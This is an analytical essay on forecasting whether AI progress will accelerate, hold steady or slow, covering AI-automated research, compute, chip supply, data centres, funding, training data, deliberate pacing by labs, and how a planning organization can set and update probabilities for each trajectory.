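In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers named the time experiments take as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so abundant labour wouldn't produce an enormous speed-up. The usual reply is that better researchers waste fewer experiments because they can choose more carefully what to test, stop failing runs early, and learn more from small models. This is plausible, and some predictions from very small models to large ones already work. But how much waste remains is unknown, and this kind of saving can run out. If half of all experiments are useless, choosing them perfectly only doubles the useful output.

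Small experiments are also less helpful if the best algorithms work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves a lot of compute in large training runs but fairly little in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Past software progress may therefore have depended on growing compute. If so, estimates of *r* from that period are too high for a world where compute stands still. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, which Davidson counts slightly against this objection. But METR isn't confident of that, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Compute is still growing, so the objection matters more for a fast explosion on fixed hardware than for the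 next year or two.

The third worry is that AI's judgment may lag, because AI improves more slowly at work with poor feedback, such as choosing a research direction. OpenAI says its own coding agents still perform unevenly in AI research. Chan and colleagues reply that AI research offers unusually quick feedback, and that in some settings models are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. They also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

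Tadepalli's high return on capability implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people, which seems to answer the worry too. But that calculation ranks tasks only by how long they take a skilled person. It counts a ten-minute decision about which project to drop as easy, although that decision may be among the last things researchers hand over.

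AI's uneven abilities could produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and even making it free would cut the total by only half. Progress would speed up sharply and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. The same happens when an algorithm is near a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast.

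Even if AI can do every task, each new generation of AI systems takes time to develop. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that progress can't become infinite at a fixed date unless the time per generation shrinks toward zero. If every generation takes three months, as large training runs can, growth can still be faster than exponential, but a three-month plan will always span about one generation. Developers may avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a model after its main training, although nobody knows how far that can go. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds that checking each new system could become more expensive, and that a bigger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next arrive sooner.

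In a July note on this research, METR (2026) listed most of these ways an acceleration could fade and judged that the evidence wasn't overwhelming for any of them. An organization shouldn't rely on any of them to hold back an acceleration.

### A one-off speed-up or acceleration that feeds on itself

A one-off speed-up can be very large. If *r* is again 1.6, the labour exponent is one half, and researchers and compute both grow by 20% a year, software improves in the long run by 1.6 × 20%, or 32% a year. If AI then does all the research while compute keeps growing by 20%, better software adds to research effort, and the long-run rate rises to 32% / (1 − 0.8), or 160% a year. Progress becomes five times as fast and stays at that rate, because a × r is below 1. In the draft, Davidson expected full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the loop fades, and doubted that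 society could cope with that.

The pace would rise for some time before reaching its new level, so an acceleration like the one at Anthropic would occur at first in both cases. A second year of rising speed wouldn't show which case is right either if AI were still taking over new kinds of research work during that year.

Better evidence would come from how the pace changes after AI already does most of the work. In a one-off speed-up, companies would report using more and more AI labour while their models gained about the same number of index points each year. Queues for experiments would lengthen, and gains would be concentrated in work that can be checked automatically with little compute, such as making models faster to run. If the acceleration feeds on itself, yearly gains would keep growing even though hiring and compute grew no faster than before. Each index point would add more to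 research productivity than the last, new model generations would arrive at shorter intervals, and AI would also find better architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. The clearest sign would be a pace that kept rising while compute stayed flat. Developers are unlikely to hold compute flat on purpose, but a chip shortage might force them to.

The index alone will be slow to distinguish a one-off speed-up from a continuing one. Suppose Anthropic's models gain a steady 29 points a year from now on in the first case, while in the second the pace starts at 29 points a year and doubles every year. After six months, the gains would be about 15 and 17 points, a difference smaller than the usual error in a single score. After a year, they would be 29 and 42. If the invented organization starts an 18-month research agenda today, it will finish with models 44 points better than now in the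 first case and 77 in the second, and it will be well into the agenda before it can tell from the scores which case it is in.

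## Listing what could slow progress

No matter how much research labour AI adds, developers still need chips, data centres with power, money and training data, and any of these could run short. Developers could also choose to slow down. The dates in this checklist are rough judgments, and the last column gives the first sign a planner would probably see.

| Cause | Earliest likely effect | First sign |
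|---|---|---|
| Too few chips | 2028, or at once after a war or embargo | Chip sales stop growing while buyers wait longer for orders |
| Late buildings and power | 2027 | Companies cut spending plans because sites aren't ready |
| Local opposition | 2028 | Companies abandon sites faster than they find new ones |
| Loss of funding | About a year after investors pull back | Companies cancel orders they have already placed |
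| Too little training data | 2027 | Larger training runs bring smaller gains in predicting text |
| Deliberate restraint | Weeks after a decision | Audited records show less computing going to capability research |

### Chips

Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need, and a new factory takes years to build, so supply can lag behind demand for a long time. For now, supply is growing fast. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 103% on a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centres.

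Nvidia forecasts sales of about $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), which would be a 12% rise. But that quarter contains an extra week, according to the summary of the company's filing in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), so sales per week would rise by only about 4%, after rising 20% in the quarter before. Nvidia doesn't seem to expect growth to stay that slow, since it has raised its growth forecast for the next fiscal year to about 75%, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports. Even that is less than the 103% of the past year. Slower percentage growth like this can slow progress even while sales keep setting records.

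A general shortage in 2027 still looks unlikely. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, about 13 times what it cost to produce the goods it sold last quarter. But these commitments only help if the suppliers deliver. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Elon Musk's claim that many of the supply deals under Jensen Huang, who recently resigned as chief executive, were handshakes without a written contract.

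### Buildings, power and local opposition

Chips need a building with enough electricity. A company can rent a few thousand chips within days, but if it needs as much power as a city, it has to find land, build, and wait for a grid connection or its own power plant. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that these waits will slow the growth of compute as projects get bigger. For example, Meta has agreed to help fund data centres with an expected cost of $41 billion, and will start leasing them in 2028 (Texas) and 2029 (Louisiana), according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Decisions companies make now will therefore mostly affect computing in 2028 and later.

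Microsoft has already cut its planned capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The cut is only 3%, and Microsoft may spend the money later, but several such cuts in the same quarter would be a warning of slower progress.

Local opposition could make the waits longer. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states sided against the data centre industry on nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

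The votes show how unpopular data centres have become, but they have probably had little effect on AI progress so far. A company blocked in one town can try another, though this takes time and money, and many of the blocked sites would not have opened before 2028 anyway. Opposition would matter much more if whole states or Congress blocked data centres too. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, oppose a recent proposal to ban AI data centres because it would slow AI research and keep new computing from helping the rest of the economy.

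### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their plans for the whole year at $720 to $740 billion and thinks a trillion dollars in 2027 is likely, which would be an increase of only about 37%.

The four companies are also running out of spare cash. Their free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year earlier. To spend $270 billion more next year, they will have to earn much more or borrow, and lenders may refuse if AI revenue is lower than expected.

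Investors can lose confidence quickly. According to *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026), Nvidia's shares fell 14% on 20 November after reports that US regulators were examining its accounting, and the company has lost about $2.7 trillion in market value since October. Ma also cites Reuters' reminder that an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Nvidia can still make chips when its share price is lower, but some of its customers pay for chips by selling shares or taking on debt, which puts them in greater danger.

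A bust would take time to affect AI research. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so chip deliveries and building work already ordered would continue for a year or more unless companies broke their contracts. Finished data centres would also remain, and their new owners might rent out computing cheaply.

The two AI winters of the 20th century suggest that a stall caused by funding cuts can last most of a decade. Both times, a few large funders lost patience within a year or two. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to a British research council that AI had not lived up to its promises. Most British universities lost their government support for AI, and large-scale funding returned only in 1983. The US Defense Department also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s. The second winter began around 1987, when the market for specialized AI computers collapsed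 and the department cut back again, and it lasted into the 1990s.

Two AI winters provide only a weak base rate, and AI companies now have paying customers, which the field mostly lacked in 1973. Research also continued during the winters. In 1989, for example, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained neural networks to read handwritten digits.

### How much slower compute would delay progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how slower growth in compute would affect time horizons. They assume that only compute for experiments limits research on algorithms, so extra labour, human or artificial, makes no difference. This assumption rules out an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

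In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms follow the idea-production law, with experiment compute as the research effort. If companies increase training compute and experiment compute at the same rate, effective compute therefore grows in proportion to that rate in the long run. Both OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew steadily up to 2025, which in this model implies

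growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where *c* is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, time horizons rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. Whitfill and colleagues don't call the test decisive, because the line levelled off somewhat at the top and they tested only two families.

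The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In this forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them must come after the slowdown starts. If the levelling off in the test is real, the delays get longer, and even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

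This forecast's baseline, a doubling time of seven months, is out of date given the 2026 data. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the older trend, gives a simple extrapolation from OpenAI's o1 model, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes, to a one-month horizon 4.8 years later. On that path, the best models would have reached a horizon of about 6 hours by November 2026. METR measured up to 27 hours, although on a different set of tasks.

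Reaching a month of work, about 167 hours, takes another 2.6 doublings from there.

| Doubling time from now on | One-month horizon |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (latest trend) | September 2027 |
| 7 months (the old baseline) | June 2028 |
| 14 months (half the old speed) | December 2029 |

Even at half the old speed, models would reach this milestone more than three years before the slowdown forecast of 2033. If the current pace continues, they will reach it before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins, so slower growth in compute would delay only later progress.

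The assumption that research labour makes no difference also looks weaker than it did in 2025, since Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version of their model in which research staff matter, and found that halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. But they counted only human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI grew 1.6-fold a year. If AI made research labour grow another tenfold in a year, the same formula would give a cut of between a quarter and a third.

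The proportional rule is still useful for turning spending figures into a rough worst case. Suppose each dollar buys 40% more computing every year (an invented figure). If spending growth falls from 84% to 37%, the amount of computing that companies buy would grow 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. Under the rule, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to about 5.2 months. Progress would clearly slow, but it would still be faster than the trend before 2025.

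### Training data

Language models are first trained to predict text, most of it written by people, and people write new text far more slowly than companies add chips. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that if trends continued, developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can repeat the same text or have models generate more, but models may learn less from either than from fresh human writing.

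There is little sign of a data shortage yet. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently published a graph of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly models predict text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says the graph shows a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. If the curve flattened while companies kept adding compute, the cause could be a shortage of data, or loss could be nearing its minimum, since no model can predict text perfectly. Nobody knows what that minimum is.

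Poor transfer between kinds of tasks may be a more important limit. Fist and Khan point out that skills learned on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to messier work. If they don't, scores in mathematics and coding would keep rising while progress slowed elsewhere, and a planner who watched only those scores would miss the slowdown.

### Slowing down on purpose

In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. Their group, the AI Futures Project, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an outright pause.

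Many supporters of pacing want something much milder. In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the letter, describes a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. By the definitions used here, that would count as acceleration. An organization that hears the labs have agreed to pace therefore can't assume that progress will fall below its recent trend.

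Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed legislation and steps by the company itself. Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and he still rejects a full pause.

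The six-week delay probably gains very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms and existing models during the six weeks, and the new model can then start from better methods.

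| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months to the same point |
| Limit of 15% on the share of computing used for capability research | 1 year to an intelligence explosion |

Amodei proposes the 60- to 90-day wait as a legal requirement, and Anthropic is trying the 14-day version. The limit on computing comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which assumes that it starts in January 2027. Gould and Bostock (2026) find similarly modest effects for the waits in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, but they use the AI Futures Project's model too, so this isn't independent confirmation. Their group also campaigns for much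 stronger measures, which gives it a reason to find mild ones inadequate. Still, the reasoning behind the low figures is sound, since a rule that leaves most research running won't slow it much.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can lose much of its lead through a delay that gives the world only a few extra days. One commenter wonders whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on other stages of training anyway, which outsiders cannot check.

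No capabilities index would show a delay of this size. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, a three-day delay amounts to about 0.2 points, and even a complete six-week halt would amount to only 3.3, less than the usual error in a single score. Planners would learn more from records of how companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean propose that independent auditors verify such records, and give an example in which capability research's share of a company's computing power falls from 64% to 19%.

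### Why restraint has no fixed probability

Safety organizations can't change how long a chip factory takes to build, but the chance of deliberate restraint depends partly on their plans, because they help write the proposals, advise lawmakers and develop the tools for checking compliance. If every group decided that restraint had a 20% chance whatever they did, and stopped working on it, the chance would fall.

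Restraint also depends on how fast AI is improving. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave the drastic speed of progress since about the summer as one of two reasons for slowing down. Restraint is therefore more likely if progress accelerates than if it stalls by itself, so a planner shouldn't treat it as independent of the speed of progress. Restraint may also spread. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that if one lab stops, others will find it easier to stop too. Early efforts might then have a much larger effect than their size suggests, or no effect if nobody follows.

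An organization can deal with this by estimating two numbers separately. The first is the chance of a real slowdown if the organization does nothing to bring it about, which belongs in its default prior. The second is how much its own work would raise that chance, which it needs when deciding whether to do the work. In the invented example of the organization with 20 staff, the first might be 20% and the second half a percentage point. Somebody outside the policy team should estimate the first number, since people who argue for a slowdown for a living may come to expect one.

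## Setting a probability for each trajectory

The evidence so far is mixed, and an organization must turn it into three percentages, one for each trajectory, before it can divide a budget. It can do this in an afternoon by choosing a measure and a period, taking base rates from more than one reference class, combining several models instead of picking one, updating on new evidence, and then testing how much the answer depends on its guesses. The percentages will be rough, but colleagues can debate a written 30% more usefully than "fairly likely".

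### Fixing the measure and the period

The invented organization with 20 staff picks the Epoch Capabilities Index and follows the best model from any developer. It looks three years ahead, to the end of 2029, because only its PhD funding takes longer than that to have an effect. For the recent trend it uses 20 points a year, roughly what METR's figure for all developers implies. Three more years at that pace would add 60 points, so the organization draws these lines, which are invented like the rest of its numbers:

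| Trajectory | Gain by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | more than 70 points |
| Steady progress | 50 to 70 points |
| Slowdown | less than 50 points |

The boundaries between trajectories can matter as much as the probabilities. A return to the earlier pace of 15 points a year would add 45 points over three years and count as a slowdown here. Two colleagues who expect the same models might therefore give a slowdown different probabilities, such as 10% from one who calls that pace steady and 40% from one who calls it slow.

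### Why the trend is a reasonable start

The causes of a measure's rise usually persist for another year or two, so a forecast that departs from the trend needs a reason. AI forecasters have done badly when they didn't start from the trend. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Judging by their explanations, many forecasters thought the test looked hard and never extrapolated its existing trend. Many also expected companies to keep quiet about high scores because these might suggest that a model was dangerous. Open Philanthropy's review of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus found that people there also underestimated progress on benchmarks, although they overestimated growth in compute.

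Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress as well as underestimate it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) mentions a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The best actual score was 81%.

Outside AI, there is good evidence for expecting trends to weaken a little. The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organized competitions since 1982 in which different methods predict the later values of real data series. In the third, which covered 3,003 series, methods that gradually flatten the trend were more accurate on average than methods that extend it in a straight line. A damped trend works like this:

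forecast after *h* years = level now + *b* × (φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where *b* is the recent yearly gain and φ (phi) is the share of each year's gain that survives into the next. With φ = 1 the trend continues unchanged. The forecasting textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos usually keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98. For a trend of 20 points a year, a φ of 0.98 gives 58 points over three years, 0.9 gives 49, and 0.8 gives 39. So even fairly mild damping would put the organization's central forecast just inside slowdown.

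I would not go that far for AI. Most of the competition series came from business, economics and population statistics, where growth seldom feeds back into itself. The AI index has sped up at least once since 2022. Damping also works because forecasters usually know nothing about what drives a series, but with AI they know a fair amount. The competitions are still a good reason to give slowdown a substantial probability when every chart is pointing upwards.

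### Base rates from several reference classes

No single set of past cases resembles AI closely enough to use alone, so the organization chooses three. It derives a rough probability from each for a three-year period, then gives half the weight to AI's own record and a quarter to each of the others.

| Reference class | Weight | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI indices, 2022 to autumn 2025 | ½ | 50% | 30% | 20% |
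| Established technologies, such as chips | ¼ | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Technologies that lost money or public support | ¼ | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| **Weighted average** | | **30%** | **45%** | **25%** |

All the percentages are invented, but each has a reason. The index sped up once in its first few years, in April 2024. Chip density doubled every two years for four decades, so nearly every three-year period looked steady. The last class contains the two AI winters and nuclear power, which many countries stopped expanding after the 1970s. The table omits long-run economic growth because it is almost useless for a three-year forecast.

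The first row stops before the speed-up of late 2025 because the organization will use that speed-up when it updates, and including it here would count it twice.

Averaging probabilities this way is safer than picking the class that seems most similar. If the analogy with chips is wrong, three quarters of the forecast is unaffected. In the fourth of Makridakis's forecasting competitions, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of several methods.

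The AI Futures Project does something similar for dates. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Each forecaster chose weights for three methods, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue. The simplest form of the programmer method uses Kokotajlo's guesses that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The speedup minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives May 2028.

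A planner can combine different people's forecasts the same way. In August, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 90%. A planner with no reason to trust one over the other would average the two and get about 70%.

### What forecasters expect

In the Forethought essay on broad timelines, Ord treats disagreement between experts as evidence in itself. To hold a narrow forecast, you have to believe you see more clearly than nearly everyone who disagrees with you, and everyone else with a narrow forecast believes the same. Most of the experts' own forecasts are also broad. Ord defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100.

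The argument is a convincing warning against narrow forecasts, but it is less useful for choosing how broad a forecast should be, because forecasts go out of date. One of Ord's main examples compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, made in 2023. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his forecast later and Erdil has moved his earlier. A mixture of old forecasts can be wide partly because it includes views that nobody holds any more. Ord's distribution also predates METR's November report.

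A probability distribution over dates for transformative AI doesn't directly give the probability of each trajectory. Ord gives a 10% chance to transformative AI within three years. Someone who shares that estimate and thinks it could come that soon only through acceleration should give acceleration at least 10%, and probably much more, since progress could accelerate without producing transformative AI within three years.

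The AI Futures Project is at the other end. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Several simple models lie behind this:

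| What the model extends | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Speed-up that Anthropic staff report | mid-2028 |

Some of these models assume no further acceleration, so the early dates are only partly evidence for it.

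METR's report strongly persuaded Davidson that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Even if it doesn't keep accelerating, his scenario includes a large one-off speed-up, which could easily add more than 70 points in three years. That would be acceleration by the organization's definition, so his view that the feedback loop "could still go either way" doesn't mean that he gives acceleration a 50% chance.

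Other writers expect slower progress. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR's report has since undermined one of his arguments, that there was no sign of acceleration yet, but his arguments from diminishing returns hold up better. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last. How much stronger the loop would have to be is very uncertain, though. Cunningham and colleagues' figures, from a different test of the loop, imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong.

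Smith also presents the opposing case from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Within a few years, AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving famous mathematical problems, and Patel thinks AI research is as easy to check and practise as mathematics. If so, AI's slow progress on research so far could be a poor guide to the next two years.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that automating tasks speeds up a field as much as people expect. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, he points to software companies, where many people expected output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have reached that point but release software only moderately faster. Between tasks, people still do work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over to AI. But in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) makes an exception for a future break such as recursive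 self-improvement, and whether such a break will happen is the question in dispute.

These sceptics' arguments mostly support moving probability from acceleration to steady progress. None of the sceptics predicts a slowdown in the organization's sense, and Naam expects progress that is "incredibly rapid" compared with nearly any other technology. The case for slowdown depends much more on limits on chips, power and money, and on deliberate restraint.

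### The forecasting record

The AI Futures Project has made unusually specific predictions, so its record is easier to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the *AI 2027* scenario in February 2026 and found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, with more data, the figure was about 75%, and in August the project estimated 70% to 90%.

The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. Growth in time horizons was on pace with the trajectory the project intended, but a third slower than the one it published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the method, since the 65% is an average across categories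 of prediction, while the median of the individual predictions was 84%.

*AI 2027* describes rapidly accelerating progress, so progress at 65% of that pace could still be accelerating and is not evidence of a slowdown.

The project also revised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. These are the median dates for an automated coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
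| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November, both forecasters came to expect the harder milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

All three revisions moved the dates earlier. Forecasters who have properly accounted for what they know shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so a long run in one direction suggests that they are reacting too slowly. But three revisions is a short run, and if each direction were equally likely, all three would agree a quarter of the time. Before 2026, Kokotajlo's dates had been getting later.

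The reasons for a revision are more informative than its direction. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to METR's new task set and to time horizons for newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. Opus 4.6 therefore shortened his forecast through both estimates, so he may have given it too much weight.

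The November revision followed a surprise, since even the most aggressive model had given less than 4% to the 1.7-fold speed-up that the project now attributes to AI. A forecaster who really trusted that 4% should have doubted the measurement. Suppose METR had an 80% chance of reporting such a speed-up if it was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't (both invented). The chance that it was real would then be

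0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

The project instead accepted the measurement and began looking for what was wrong with its model, without reaching a firm conclusion. That seems reasonable, since the model was largely built on judgment. But one of its new forecasts, with a median of February 2027, uses only the old model's runs that match the measured 1.7. Those runs are rare and extreme, and the project thinks the model that produced them has failed. When it also requires the runs to show a slower speed-up in May, the predicted dates move later.

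### Updating on METR's report

To update, the organization estimates how likely METR's report would have been if each trajectory were true. It multiplies each starting probability by that likelihood, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 100%. Only the ratios between the likelihoods affect the result.

The trend of 20 points a year already reflects the public index scores, which show little about whether the pace will rise again. METR's judgment that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic is more informative, because a speed-up from that source is more likely to continue. Taking that judgment at face value, the organization gives the report a likelihood of 0.6 if progress will accelerate, 0.25 if it will stay steady, and 0.1 if it will slow.

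| | Acceleration | Steady progress | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Likelihood at face value | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Result | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Discounted likelihood | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Result carried forward** | **42%** | **42%** | **16%** |

In the first calculation, the products are 0.18, 0.1125 and 0.025, which add up to 0.3175, and 0.18 is 57% of that total.

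The organization applies the discount because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind METR's judgment. It considers two possibilities and weights them equally. In one, the redacted evidence supports METR's reading, and the first set of likelihoods is right. In the other, the evidence is so ambiguous that METR could have written much the same report under any trajectory, and the likelihoods are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.3. Averaging the two sets gives 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2.

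Acceleration began two thirds as probable as steady progress. The discounted report is 1.5 times as likely under acceleration as under steady progress, so the two trajectories become equally probable.

A harsher discount would be difficult to justify, since METR's staff saw the redacted material and could freely publish their overall conclusions.

### Testing the result

The organization then checks which of its guesses matter. It repeats the calculation with two other starting points, 20/50/30 and 40/40/20, and records the probability of acceleration:

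| Starting probability of acceleration | Ignoring the report | Discounted | At face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 44% |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 57% |
| 40% | 40% | 53% | 67% |

Starting from the middle of the table, removing the discount changes the answer by 15 percentage points, while changing the starting probability by 10 points changes it by 11 or 12. So the staff should spend at least as much time discussing how much to trust METR as discussing reference classes. If a decision would be the same at 30% and at 57%, they can make it without further debate about the probability.

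The likelihood for slowdown needs its own test. Of the 25% the organization had given to slowdown, 20 points were for deliberate restraint. METR's report makes a technical slowdown look less likely, but alarming news about fast progress could make governments and companies more willing to hold back. If the likelihood is 0.3 for restraint and stays at 0.1 for other causes, the probability of slowdown is 19% instead of 16%. The organization keeps 16%, because a three-point difference would not change any plan it is considering. A group that works mainly on agreements to slow AI development should probably separate the two kinds of slowdown from the start.

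### How these estimates go wrong

Planning on a single year is probably the most common mistake. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work peaks in 2028, but it gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Someone told only "2028" would learn very little of this. An organization is likely making this mistake if its hiring plan or strategy document names a year without a percentage and doesn't say what happens if the year passes quietly. Ord adds that when a named year goes by without incident, people tend to dismiss everyone who mentioned it. Losing credibility this way would seriously harm a group that advises governments.

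Some organizations make the opposite mistake and follow the latest news too closely. Naam saw no acceleration in late September, and METR reported one less than six weeks later. A planner who took each at face value would have switched defaults within a single autumn. The sign of this mistake is a probability that moves after every major release, and moves more when people talk about the release more. Ord recommends spending less time on daily AI news. Writing down how likely a result would be under each trajectory before a release also helps. A new record score, for example, might be 95% likely under acceleration, 90% under steady progress and 80% under slowdown. Seeing one would raise the probability of acceleration from 30% to only 32%.

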